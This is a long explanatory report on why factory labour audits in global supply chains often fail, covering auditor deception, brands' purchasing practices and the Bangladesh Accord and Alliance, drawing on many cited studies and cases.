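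Research across many companies is difficult because few disclose their audit results. *Private regulation of labor standards in global supply chains* (Kuruvilla, 2021) draws on more than 20,000 audits from several industries and countries over seven years, and on records from Indian factories that auditors had visited repeatedly. One home products retailer stood out because its suppliers had made remarkable progress in a short time. Its record suggests that rapid gains can follow private monitoring, but a growing body of research indicates that such programmes have not generally produced lasting improvements.

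Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, examined the Chinese factories in two supply chains, one for clothing and one for home products. Factories with higher audit scores did not have fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security contributions. Neither did factories that had supplied the brand for longer or sold it a larger share of their output. The finding on share of output is consistent with the Nike data, in which the suppliers that depended most on the company had some of the lowest scores.

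## Why factory audits miss violations or fail to correct them

After years of inspections, most of Nike's suppliers had the same grades as before or worse ones. An audit can fail because the auditor misses a violation or because nobody corrects the violations the auditor reports. Better auditors would find more violations, but they cannot help much where a manager already knows about the violations and has no money or reason to correct them.

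The threat of losing orders can also make violations harder to detect. *Audit Deception*, by Transparentem, a group that investigates labour abuses, says that a buyer that learns of violations may watch a supplier more closely or drop it. Managers therefore have a reason to hide violations as well as to correct them.

### How suppliers deceive auditors

Factory managers often know weeks in advance when auditors will arrive, and can use the time to clear the exits, hand out gloves and tell under-age workers to stay away. They can also prepare a second set of books showing legal working hours and overtime pay. Auditors can't detect the falsification by checking the arithmetic, because the false figures are consistent with each other.

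Some suppliers pay for help passing audits. Sarosh Kuruvilla, the Cornell University professor who studied Chinese factories' audit scores, found coaching services in China that promised a "100%" pass rate, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. Some of these services falsified wage and overtime records.

Managers may coach workers on what to say or threaten to dismiss them for saying anything else. Workers may also keep quiet because they fear the factory will lose its orders after a bad audit. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021), which documents deception in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, reports that recruiters sometimes hide abuses from the supplier, so a manager can mislead an auditor without knowing it. Audits usually miss hidden subcontractors, and sending out extra work can improve the audited factory's overtime record.

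*Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, in The Conversation, summarises results from audit data that Kuruvilla's team spent two years persuading companies to share. About 45 per cent of 40,458 audits over seven years relied on falsified or unreliable information. The share was more than half in China and India, which had 78 per cent of the audits. These figures imply that it was no more than about 27 per cent in the other 11 countries combined.

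The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. Careless record-keeping would not obviously favour the factories, so deliberate falsification is a more likely explanation for much of the unreliability. ICIJ reports from the same research that almost a third of audits were falsified. This figure is lower perhaps because records can be unreliable without being fake. Outsiders cannot easily check the results because the companies shared their data under nondisclosure agreements.

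### The Ernst & Young audit in Vietnam

Ernst & Young (1997) recorded serious violations at Tae Kwang Vina, the Nike supplier whose audit leaked in November 1997, but passed the factory anyway. In several sections, fumes of toluene, a solvent workers used to clean shoe soles, were 6 to 177 times the permitted level. More than half the workers in sections that used chemicals wore no masks or gloves. The auditors checked payroll records for 50 workers and noted 48 cases of people having to work beyond the legal maximum hours. They also counted 104 employees under 18, which broke the factory's own policy.

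The auditors took their most alarming figures from Vietnamese public bodies. One provincial health centre had measured the fumes, and another had examined 165 workers from three chemical sections and found respiratory disease in 128 of them. Its staff advised moving sick workers away from chemicals, but the auditors listed seven who were still working with chemicals five months later. Local officials had detected many of the problems, even though Nike's code was supposed to make up for weak local enforcement.

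Ernst & Young nonetheless wrote that the factory had complied with Nike's code and with the memorandum of understanding that Nike's suppliers had to sign. The memorandum required suppliers to follow local rules on overtime and workplace safety, so this conclusion contradicted the auditors' own findings.

One reason may be that Nike had defined the job narrowly. Ernst & Young stated that it had carried out only the procedures Nike requested and would not comment on whether they were sufficient. Lack of expertise was another problem. Garrett Brown, a California workplace safety inspector who reviewed the audit, told Mother Jones that none of the auditors appeared to have any training in occupational health and safety.

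### What O'Rourke saw auditors miss

A factory worker had leaked the audit to Dara O'Rourke, then a United Nations consultant in Vietnam. O'Rourke later went with PricewaterhouseCoopers auditors to factories in Shanghai and Seoul, and checked the firm's findings on a third factory in Indonesia, as he described in *Monitoring the Monitors* (2000). The firm had carried out more than 6,000 factory audits in 1999, for clients including Nike, Disney and Walmart.

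The auditors found minor violations but missed major ones. They did not report that the Korean and Indonesian factories used benzene, which causes cancer, as a spot cleaner. They rated the Korean factory's hours "Acceptable", although it neither recorded nor paid overtime and people were working overtime on the day of the visit. They also did not question time cards that appeared to have been filled in with a single pen.

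O'Rourke traced these mistakes to the auditors' methods. They asked managers for records at the opening meeting, which gave the managers time to alter them, and had the Chinese managers type wage and hours data into the auditors' spreadsheet. Managers helped choose the workers for interviews and brought them to the office. In China, each interview took place in a manager's office and lasted seven to ten minutes. In Korea, an auditor skipped the questions on freedom of association because the factory had no union. The tour of that factory took up 30 minutes of a five-and-a-half-hour visit.

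Three factories are a small sample, and O'Rourke was already a prominent critic of Nike's monitoring. But the auditors had known for months that he would be watching, so he probably saw them at their best. They also failed in ways that didn't involve being fooled, such as advising managers in China on how to exceed the legal overtime limits.

### The certified factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate from the Italian company RINA under Social Accountability 8000, one of the stricter labour standards. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* recounts that RINA had never visited the factory. RINA had passed the inspection to another company, RI&CA, which had no accreditation from the body overseeing the standard and had an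 unusually high approval rate in Pakistan.

Investigators found no fire alarms, an illegally built wooden mezzanine and two permanently locked exits on the second floor. Survivors said they had been forced to lie to auditors under threat of dismissal. One worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers were put up only on the days auditors came.

RINA said that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions then changed. It also said it had photographs of emergency exits. Managers could have locked doors and taken down extinguishers after the auditors left, but it is less likely that they removed a fire alarm system and built an illegal floor in two months.

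Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* includes a statement from KiK, the German retailer that was the factory's main customer. KiK said that independent auditors had inspected the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings remained. If KiK's account is right, auditors had cleared a factory whose exits were locked on the night of the fire. The clean record may also have given the owners and KiK less reason to spend money on making the building safer.

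The accreditation body later revised the standard's fire-safety requirements, and the standard's board banned subcontracted audits in Pakistan. The ban dealt with one clear weakness, but factories can still prepare for inspections by a certifier's own staff.

### How the choice of auditor affects the results

Measuring how much the choice of auditor usually matters requires data from many audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory and controlled for the year and the size of the audit team. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it was unlikely to have sent stricter ones to worse factories.

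The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The table shows how that number changed with the team and with who paid.

| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | 2% more |
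| Supplier or its agent paid instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |

Auditors who return to a factory may grow friendly with its managers or keep looking for the same problems. Interviewees in the auditing business said that women on the production line speak more openly to female auditors. The study could not confirm these explanations. Having a graduate degree made no clear difference to how many violations auditors found. Auditors found more with more years at the auditing company, but each additional year added less.

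Auditors found an average of only 0.2 more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A surprise visit may expose a blocked aisle but not false records that managers keep ready all year. The researchers had no independent record of factory conditions, so they could not count violations that every audit team missed. They left out freedom of association because auditors interpret it differently from country to country.

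### The Gujarat trial

The best causal evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control, not labour inspection. In Gujarat, a state in western India, high-polluting plants had to hire and pay private auditors, who reported to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants, most of them textile plants. They randomly assigned 233 to a different audit system and left 240 under the old one.

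The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy.

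Accuracy depended on the gap between an auditor's reading and the engineers' repeat reading. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated:

Gap = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of repeat readings

Each auditor's score was the average of two numbers, the mean gap for water pollutants and the mean gap for air pollutants. A score of zero meant that the readings agreed on average. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

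Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, or fine airborne dust. Repeat readings by engineers showed that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors were 28.8 percentage points more likely than the engineers to report a reading within the limit. The new system reduced that gap by 23.4 points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so choosing better auditors cannot explain the result. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

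The trial introduced its changes together, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from changing who paid. Short and colleagues found only an 8 per cent difference when the supplier paid, but in their data the buyer nearly always chose which factories to audit, and no one systematically repeated the audits. This suggests that changing who pays may have little effect unless someone also checks the auditors' work.

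Labour audits would be harder to reform this way. An engineer can measure smoke again ten days later, but a frightened worker may not give the same answer in a second interview. The plants in the trial also faced a regulator that had cut off water or electricity to nearly 10 per cent of them in the year before. Gujarat later adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

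### Violations that nobody corrects

Even after an accurate audit, a factory needs the means to correct the violations. The price a brand pays may not cover better ventilation or the extra workers needed to reduce overtime. If missing a deadline for corrections has no effect on orders, a manager can save money by delaying them and promising them again at the next audit.

Ernst & Young's recommendations for Tae Kwang Vina set no deadlines or budgets. The auditors wrote that the factory should "consider" how to reduce its black smoke and should pay more attention to toluene. Health officials had already asked for at least 30 fans in the canteen, but managers were still considering the request. Democracy Now!'s *Nike Audit Report* (1997) noted that the audit then stayed confidential for ten months. Sports Business Daily's *New Air for Nike* (1999) reported that the factory's air improved after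 the audit leaked, although O'Rourke still saw significant problems there. Nike might have made these improvements anyway, but it had more reason to hurry once the audit was public.

Evidence from larger samples is mixed. Short and colleagues found 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit than at its first, 2.2 fewer at the third and 2.8 fewer at the fourth. This could reflect real corrections, better concealment or both. Kuruvilla's team found that the average number of violations per audit hardly changed between 2011 and 2018, according to Labor Solutions' *Are audits effective in reducing risks?* (2021), and judged corrective plans largely ineffective. Both results can be right if new factories with many violations keep joining the sample as those already in it improve.

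A buyer's bargaining power seems to help get violations corrected. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, found that suppliers were more likely to correct a violation when the buyer took more of their output and had more alternative suppliers. In the Nike data, by contrast, factories that did more of their work for the company scored lower, but a factory can start with poor conditions and still correct more of the violations auditors report.

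### The case for keeping audits

Audits do catch some serious violations. Auditors can see a blocked exit or a missing first-aid kit. Managers at auditing companies told Short and colleagues that experienced staff learn to detect child labour even when the children are absent, and the Fair Labor Association's high correction rate for child labour suggests that companies act on such findings. Despite its work on deception, Transparentem calls audits a crucial tool for brands with distant suppliers. O'Rourke thought independent monitoring could help if auditors published their findings and let workers and local groups verify them.

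Brands can also choose better auditors. At one global clothing brand, Palmarozzo and her co-authors found that the company's own staff recorded more violations than outside auditors, even though campaigners usually trust outsiders more. Outside auditors recorded more violations when the brand's staff also audited factories in the same market, or when the brand switched auditing firms between visits. In a separate study of audits of companies' management systems, auditors recorded fewer violations remotely than in person.

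Critics doubt that such changes go far enough. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025) warned that the European Union's due diligence law, which requires companies to look for abuses in their supply chains, could entrench social audits despite their poor record. Human Trafficking Search's summary of the same title describes auditors who found reasons to dismiss workers' testimony. At Hong Seng Knitting, the Thai factory where Nike workers later recovered their pay, monitors accepted that low-paid employees had given up the money freely. The report also alleges that Intertek, an auditing firm, wrote up one audit of V.K. Garment, another supplier, in three different ways.

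Auditors seldom face legal consequences for inaccurate reports, according to AsiaGlobal Online. The V.K. Garment dispute has reached the British courts, where the workers' allegations will get scrutiny that confidential audits rarely receive.

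## How brands' prices and deadlines work against their own codes

A supplier may break a brand's code to meet the same brand's price and deadline. A brand's purchasing practices are how it sets and later changes its suppliers' prices, deadlines and order sizes. The brand's compliance staff may ask a factory for shorter hours and full overtime pay while its buyers ask for a lower price and faster delivery. The buyers place the orders, so a factory manager who can't satisfy both departments has good reason to satisfy the buyers.

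In a passage quoted in *Squeezing workers' rights in global supply chains* (Anner, 2019), Nike acknowledged that every change of style makes a factory less efficient and adds to the hours it asks people to work. Anner argued that unpredictable orders have a similar effect. Owners who don't know how much work they will have next month hire too few people for the busy periods. When a large order arrives, they rely on overtime and subcontract what they still cannot finish. They also look for cheap buildings, because the rent is due even when there are no orders.

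### An invented example

Suppose a factory agrees to sew 100,000 shirts at $4 each. Its 250 workers earn $1 an hour and together make 2,500 shirts in an eight-hour day, so the order takes 40 working days. Wages come to $80,000 and fabric, rent and other costs come to $290,000, which leaves a profit of $30,000, or 7.5 per cent of the $400,000 price.

The buyer then asks for a 5 per cent discount, which costs the factory $20,000. That is only 20 cents a shirt, but it equals two-thirds of its profit or a quarter of its wage bill. The fabric supplier and the landlord are unlikely to accept less, so wages are the easiest cost to cut.

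Now suppose that the buyer changes the collar and approves the new design ten working days late, but keeps the shipping date. The workers have only 30 days to do 40 days' sewing, so each must work 10 hours and 40 minutes a day, or 64 hours in a six-day week, above Nike's 60-hour limit. If the law requires double pay for overtime, the wage bill rises by $20,000, even if the factory finds other work for its staff during the delay.

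| | Original terms | 5% discount | Ten-day delay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $400,000 | $380,000 | $400,000 | $380,000 |
| Fabric, rent and other costs | $290,000 | $290,000 | $290,000 | $290,000 |
| Wages, with overtime paid in full | $80,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit or loss | $30,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |

With both changes, a factory that pays its workers correctly loses $10,000. If it pays only the ordinary rate for overtime, it makes $10,000 but has to show auditors false records. It could also send 25,000 shirts to a cheaper workshop that no auditor has visited. If it ships late, it might face a penalty or lose the next order. A more efficient factory could absorb some of the cost, as the Mexican plant that switched to lean production might have done.

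### Falling prices in Bangladesh

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building that housed several clothing factories in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,000 people. The disaster increased pressure on brands to improve conditions in Bangladesh, and that December the minimum wage rose from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month (about $39 to $68). Suppliers therefore had to pay higher wages, but the prices they received fell.

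In *Binding Power*, Anner (2018) calculated that the price of Bangladeshi trousers sold to the United States fell by 13 per cent after the collapse. Most of the fall came between 2015 and 2017, when cotton prices rose by 22 per cent, so cheaper cotton does not explain it. The exchange rate made little difference, because the taka lost less than 4 per cent against the dollar over the period and local costs were only a small part of the total. Anner concluded that buyers had used their bargaining power to push prices down.

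He also surveyed 223 Bangladeshi factories in 2016 and 2017. Their average price per garment had fallen from $5.03 in 2011 to $4.64 in 2016. The average lead time, the time a factory has to make and ship an order, had shortened from about 93 days to 86. Profit margins had fallen by 13 per cent, to an average of 7.7 per cent, so owners had absorbed part of the price cuts.

Factory owners have an interest in blaming buyers, and the manufacturers' association helped Anner arrange the visits. But the trade figures for trousers show the same trend. It is harder to establish how much the lower prices harmed workers, because a factory that becomes more productive can also charge less.

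According to Harvard Business School's *Predatory Purchasing Practices in Global Supply Chains and the Employment Relations Squeeze*, Anner found that suppliers under pressure in India in 2017 and 2018 raised hourly quotas, used more overtime and sent more work to unregistered factories. Some managers abused workers verbally or physically to make them work faster.

Subcontracting of this kind may be much more common than brands assume. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) examined more than 30,000 clothing orders from a company that manages supply chains for retailers, and reported that suppliers had subcontracted 36 per cent of them without permission. Nike's 2004 estimate for its own suppliers was about 5 per cent, although it counted factories instead of orders.

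### Orders below cost

In 2016 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, surveyed suppliers in many industries. Vaughan-Whitehead and Pinedo Caro reported in *Purchasing practices and working conditions in global supply chains* that 39 per cent of the suppliers had accepted an order priced below the cost of production in the past year. In textiles and clothing the figure was 52 per cent.

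Of the suppliers that had sold below cost, 77 per cent did so to secure future orders and 55 per cent to keep an advantage over competitors. About a third cited pressure from customers, rising to 46 per cent in the clothing, textile, leather and footwear industries, and 14 per cent had sometimes miscalculated their costs. Follow-up interviews suggested that below-cost orders were a minority and that suppliers tried to make up the loss on other orders. That is harder to do for a factory with only one or two customers.

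Only 17 per cent of the suppliers surveyed said that more than 90 per cent of their orders came with enough time, and 59 per cent said that short lead times caused overtime. Suppliers reported that when a government raised the minimum wage, only a quarter of their customers were willing to raise the prices they paid to reflect it. In Bangladesh, only 17 per cent of customers were willing. More than 90 per cent of suppliers had customers who expected them to follow a code of conduct, but about half of these suppliers received no help in doing so, and only 9 per cent received financial help.

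These results come from 1,454 suppliers, or 3.5 per cent of the 41,387 that the ILO contacted, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Suppliers that had enough time for less than half of their orders reported weekly hours only 2.7 per cent longer than suppliers with enough time for all of them, in a comparison that controlled for factory size, industry and the country's level of development. Wages were 11 per cent lower where buyers imposed prices below cost. Both findings are correlations, and a badly run factory might pay poorly and also have to accept worse terms.

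### The cancellations of 2020

In spring 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic closed shops, many brands cancelled orders or postponed payment, sometimes for clothes that factories had already made. A supplier usually buys the fabric and pays its workers well before the brand pays. If the buyer in the invented example had cancelled the finished shirts, the factory would have spent $370,000 and received nothing. Unless it could sell the shirts elsewhere, it would need the profit from more than 12 similar orders to recover the loss.

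Campaigners publicly named brands that had not promised to pay. Several large companies then agreed to pay in full for orders finished or in production, while others asked for discounts or more time. The public pressure worked much as it had in the 1990s, but this time campaigners were asking brands to pay their suppliers rather than inspect them.

Even before the pandemic, Bangladeshi managers told Anner that buyers were taking longer to pay, which led factories to pay their workers late, according to *Squeezing Workers' Rights in Global Supply Chains*, Harvard Business School's summary of his 2019 article. In a presentation for the ILO, Vaughan-Whitehead (2021) said the pandemic had confirmed and even worsened existing inequalities in supply chains.

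### Whether compliance earns more orders

Brands could offset some of this pressure by giving more work to factories that treat workers well. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, by Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, found that one retailer did not do this. The company, given the pseudonym Active Inc., was a mid-sized North American seller of sports clothing and equipment with about 70 suppliers. The researchers matched 6,403 purchase orders from 2012 to 2015 with the company's records of 1,940 violations.

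If anything, Active ordered more from factories whose conditions worsened. When a factory's violations rose from the lower half of the range to the upper half, its orders the next season were about $243,000 higher, with a likely range of $21,000 to $465,000. Lower prices and faster delivery did not explain the increase. Some of the researchers' other tests showed no clear link between violations and orders, but none showed that fewer violations led to more orders.

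In October 2014, for example, auditors discovered that one clothing factory had falsified its records to hide Sunday work. Active's compliance team met the factory's managers and pressed them to change, but within about a month Active's buyers had placed five more orders there. Orders over three months came to $2.3 million, and most were for delivery after July 2015, so the buyers could probably have waited. The factory then corrected nearly all its violations, but Active soon dropped it because of poor quality and late deliveries.

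Active did impose its strongest penalty, dropping a supplier, on 13 factories, ten of them from the half with more violations. One of these had fined workers for errors and refused to show auditors its disciplinary records. "I will not do this," its manager wrote. Active moved many of its products to a Latin American factory that had a better labour record and charged slightly more.

The researchers called the gap between persuading a factory and dropping it the "missing middle". Interviews suggested that it came from the way Active placed orders. Active usually relied on a single factory for each style, and preparing another could take months of sampling. Factories also set minimum order sizes, which were hard for a mid-sized company to meet if it split its orders. Several buyers saw compliance as pass or fail, and key compliance managers did not attend the meetings where buyers allocated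 orders.

Distelhorst and Locke (2018), in *Does Compliance Pay?*, found a more encouraging pattern at a sourcing agent, a company that connects retailers with factories. The agent served hundreds of importers and graded the labour standards of more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries from A to D. In 2012, factories graded A or B received 64 per cent more orders by value than those graded C or D. But they were also larger and had better quality and delivery records, so their labour standards may not explain the extra orders.

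The researchers therefore compared each factory with itself between 2009 and 2012. When a factory's grade rose from a C or D to an A or B, its orders rose by 4 per cent on average, with a likely range of 1 to 7 per cent. The effect was clear only in clothing, the industry that anti-sweatshop campaigners had targeted most, which suggests that campaigns had influenced what importers bought. However, when the researchers allowed each factory to follow its own trend, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out zero.

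A 4 per cent increase may not pay for much. The data did not show whether importers bought more goods or paid higher prices. If a factory with a 2 per cent profit margin sold 4 per cent more at the same price, its extra profit would be 0.08 per cent of its original sales, before any spending on compliance. If it sold the same quantity for 4 per cent more, its profit would roughly triple. The agent's records also left out other customers, who might have reduced their orders when the factory improved. Most of the factories still had a grade of C or D.

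### Gap's threat to drop factories

Until mid-2016, the American retailer Gap Inc. gave factories that failed an audit extra help with their corrective plans and rarely dropped them. It then kept providing help, but the managers who placed its orders also warned factories that they could lose Gap's business if they did not pass in future. Factories usually had one more chance. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations*, Gap dropped more than 40 per cent of the factories that failed twice in a row in 2017 and 2018.

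Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, studied 1,366 of Gap's suppliers in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019. Comparing all the factories that failed with all those that passed would be misleading, since factories that failed had more violations to correct. The researchers instead used a regression discontinuity design, which focuses on factories close to the pass mark. A factory one point below the mark is probably much like one a point above it, but only the first receives a failing grade. The effect of failing is then:

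Effect = predicted next score just below the pass mark − predicted next score just above it

This works only if factories can't adjust their scores to finish just above the pass mark. Gap's formula covered more than 700 types of violation, and auditors learned the result only after returning to the office and entering their findings in a computer. The researchers found no unusual cluster of scores just above the pass mark.

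From 2010 to 2014, factories that failed a Gap audit received only help and closer monitoring, and failing had almost no effect on their next score. After Gap added a threat of punishment, failing raised a factory's next score by 11.6 points (likely range 2.8 to 20.4) and made it 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next audit. Amengual and Distelhorst (2025) reported the same 22-point effect in the version of the study published in the *Strategic Management Journal*.

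There is some evidence that factories improved rather than just hiding violations better. Better Work, the programme run partly by the ILO, carried out its own unannounced audits at some of the same factories. These also showed an improvement after Gap introduced the threat and none before, although the estimate for the later period is based on only about 40 audits.

After the change, factories that failed an audit still averaged 16.3 violations at the next one, down from 21.6. The most serious violations, such as blocked exits and verbal abuse, fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per factory. Like other audits, these could not show whether workers became freer to organise.

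Other changes at Gap could have contributed to the result. The clearest evidence that help alone did not work comes from 2010 to 2014, when Gap used a different scoring system. In the 18 months just before the new policy, there were too few audits to rule out that help alone had an effect as large as the later one. The researchers interviewed Gap's managers and found no other major change in how Gap treated factories that failed. The result also held when they left out Bangladesh, where new safety programmes had begun after Rana Plaza.

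### Why the results differ

The three companies had different amounts of power over their suppliers. Gap often bought more than a third of a factory's output, and half of its suppliers had worked with it for more than six years. Those long-term suppliers improved by 20 to 28 points after the threat, while newer ones showed no clear change. A factory with years of business to lose has more reason to spend money on compliance. Active was a smaller customer, and one of its suppliers preferred to lose the business.

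At Active and the sourcing agent, researchers asked whether buyers responded to better conditions, while at Gap they asked whether factories responded to a threat. Active could not easily move a few orders from one factory to another, whereas the agent's customers had thousands of factories to choose from. Gap did not need to adjust every order, because its buyers could credibly threaten to end the whole relationship. Nike set no hard deadlines for factories with poor grades, which may help explain why most of its suppliers did not improve.

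A brand that carries out a threat to leave a factory can no longer press for better conditions there, and the workers may lose their jobs. In electronics, KnowTheChain (2025) described a complaint alleging that Panasonic and Sony made matters worse by leaving a supplier after reports that the supplier had not paid many of its workers. The Gap study also did not find that the company paid more for the improvements it demanded. A factory with a thin margin may be able to clear its exits at little cost, but it can't always afford shorter hours if the brand pays the same price.

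### Attempts to change how brands buy

Some efforts to improve purchasing rely on voluntary guidance. Human Rights Watch has urged brands to monitor their own buying as well as their suppliers' conduct. The British Ethical Trading Initiative and its Danish and Norwegian counterparts published a guide to responsible buying that draws on the ILO survey. The Fair Labor Association asks member companies to show that their orders correlate with suppliers' labour results, which Active could not have shown.

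Another approach is to let suppliers rate their buyers, as the Better Buying initiative does. The ratings are anonymous because a supplier that openly criticises a customer may lose its orders. They can reveal late payments and unrealistic deadlines that a factory audit would miss, but a brand can still ignore its ratings.

Contracts can give suppliers firmer protection. In the ILO survey, only 45 per cent of suppliers said their written contracts usually specified who would pay when an order changed. In the invented example, a clause making the buyer pay for its late changes would have covered the extra $20,000 in overtime, though a supplier might be afraid to enforce it against its largest customer. The Accord, a binding safety agreement that brands and unions signed after Rana Plaza, made brands share responsibility for the cost of repairs.

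Brands have made limited progress on their purchasing practices. In a report for the tenth anniversary of the Rana Plaza collapse, researchers at New York University concluded that large export factories in Bangladesh had become safer but that brands' purchasing practices still harmed workers there, according to Just Style. Technology companies may be doing even worse. In KnowTheChain's 2025 assessment of the industry, companies scored an average of 5 out of 100 for purchasing practices, and 84 per cent scored zero.

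The American tariffs of 2025 and 2026 gave brands another cost to pass on. The importer pays the tariff but can ask its suppliers for a discount to recover some of it. At the average margin in Anner's Bangladeshi survey, a 5 per cent discount would take about two-thirds of a factory's profit. A contract could settle in advance who bears such a cost, but only a quarter of suppliers in the ILO survey said their contracts usually covered how the two sides would share risk and investment.

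## The binding Bangladesh Accord compared with the company-run Alliance

On 23 April 2013 large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh. It was an office building, but several clothing factories operated on its upper floors. The next day the bank and shops on the lower floors stayed closed, but factory managers told several thousand garment workers to go in. The building collapsed and killed 1,134 people.

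Shortly before Rana Plaza collapsed, auditors had inspected two of its factories, Phantom Apparels and New Wave Style, against an industry code (Donaghey and Reinecke, *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*, 2017). Croucher, Houssart and colleagues report in *Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord* (2018) that an auditing firm had also inspected Rana Plaza in 2011 and 2012 for a large North American brand. Five months before the collapse, a fire at Tazreen Fashions, another Bangladeshi factory, had killed at least 112 people who could not get out through locked exits. Auditors had visited that factory only weeks before the fire.

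Campaigners argued that more audits of this kind would not protect anyone. They wanted brands to sign a binding agreement with unions, which an arbitrator or court could enforce.

### Why brands split into two schemes

In 2012 the Worker Rights Consortium and the Clean Clothes Campaign had already worked with Bangladeshi unions on a draft memorandum that would commit brands to invest in building safety. It needed at least four companies to take effect, but only two signed, the American company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo. A month after Rana Plaza, more than 40 companies had signed its successor, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013). Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* lists H&M, Marks & Spencer, Tesco and Benetton among the first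 signatories. More than 200 companies from 20 countries eventually joined.

Walmart and Gap did not sign the Accord. Boudreau explained in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* that several American retailers refused because unions were parties to it and could take brands to binding arbitration. In July 2013 these retailers launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which grew to 29 companies, nearly all of them North American. Its members included Target, Costco, Macy's and Fruit of the Loom.

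Some companies joined neither. Ahlquist and Mosley (2021), in *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives*, used American customs records to identify companies that imported clothes from Bangladesh and could have joined. Companies were more likely to join if they had well-known consumer brands, had publicly traded shares or imported a lot from Bangladesh. Companies based in the United States were less likely to join, particularly the Accord. These findings resemble the 1990s campaigns, which put pressure mainly on famous names. Ahlquist and Mosley could trace only a minority of American clothing imports from Bangladesh to members of either scheme. Donaghey and Reinecke reported another count in which the Alliance's members alone accounted for 90 per cent, so the true coverage is uncertain.

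### What the brands promised

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is seven pages long and much more specific than most codes of conduct. It provided for a chief safety inspector who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory. A steering committee of brands and unions hired the inspector but could not interfere with inspections or the publication of reports. The inspector had two weeks to write a report on each inspection and at most six to publish the report with the factory's repair plan. Brands then had to require the factory to finish the repairs by fixed deadlines.

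The Accord also dealt with the cost of repairs, which ordinary codes leave to the supplier. Brands had to negotiate commercial terms that made it "financially feasible" for their main suppliers to keep their buildings safe, whether through prices, loans, joint investments or direct payment. They also promised to keep ordering at least as much from these factories for two years, as long as the business remained commercially viable and the factory met their terms. An owner who borrowed to install fire doors would have some assurance of future income, though the exceptions left brands considerable room to reduce orders.

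If a factory refused to cooperate, its customers had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe. When a factory closed for repairs, brands had to require it to keep paying its workers for up to six months.

The Alliance copied several of these features. The table compares the two schemes' main terms.

| | Accord | Alliance |
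|---|---|---|
| Parties | Brands, two global union federations and Bangladeshi unions | Companies only |
| Governing body | Up to three company and three union seats, with a neutral chair from the ILO | Four company seats, outside experts and an independent chair, with unions only on an advisory committee |
| Claims against a brand | Unions can bring them | Unions and workers cannot bring them |
| Arbitration | Binding, and enforceable in the brand's home courts | No commitment |
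| Cost of repairs | Brands must agree terms that make repairs affordable | No duty to adjust prices |
| Orders | Maintained for two years, with exceptions | No commitment |
| Inspection reports | Published within six weeks | Published online, though not at first |
| Factories that refuse repairs | Brands must warn them and then stop buying | Suspension from all members' supplier lists |
| Length of commitment | Five years | At least two years |

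The Alliance was stricter in one respect. The Regulatory Review's *Will Dueling Standards Improve Worker Safety in Bangladesh?* (2013) noted that it promised to inspect every factory within a year, while the Accord allowed two years and required only limited inspections of minor suppliers. Alliance members also paid up to $1 million a year each, twice the Accord's maximum.

The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety described its terms as legally binding. Björn Fasterling, a law professor at EDHEC Business School in France, thought critics were wrong to treat only the Accord as binding. He noted that joining either scheme was voluntary, but a company that joined the Alliance took on enforceable duties to fund it and further its aims. The *Alliance Member Agreement* committed members to pay into a Worker Safety Fund, with fees based on how much clothing they bought from Bangladesh.

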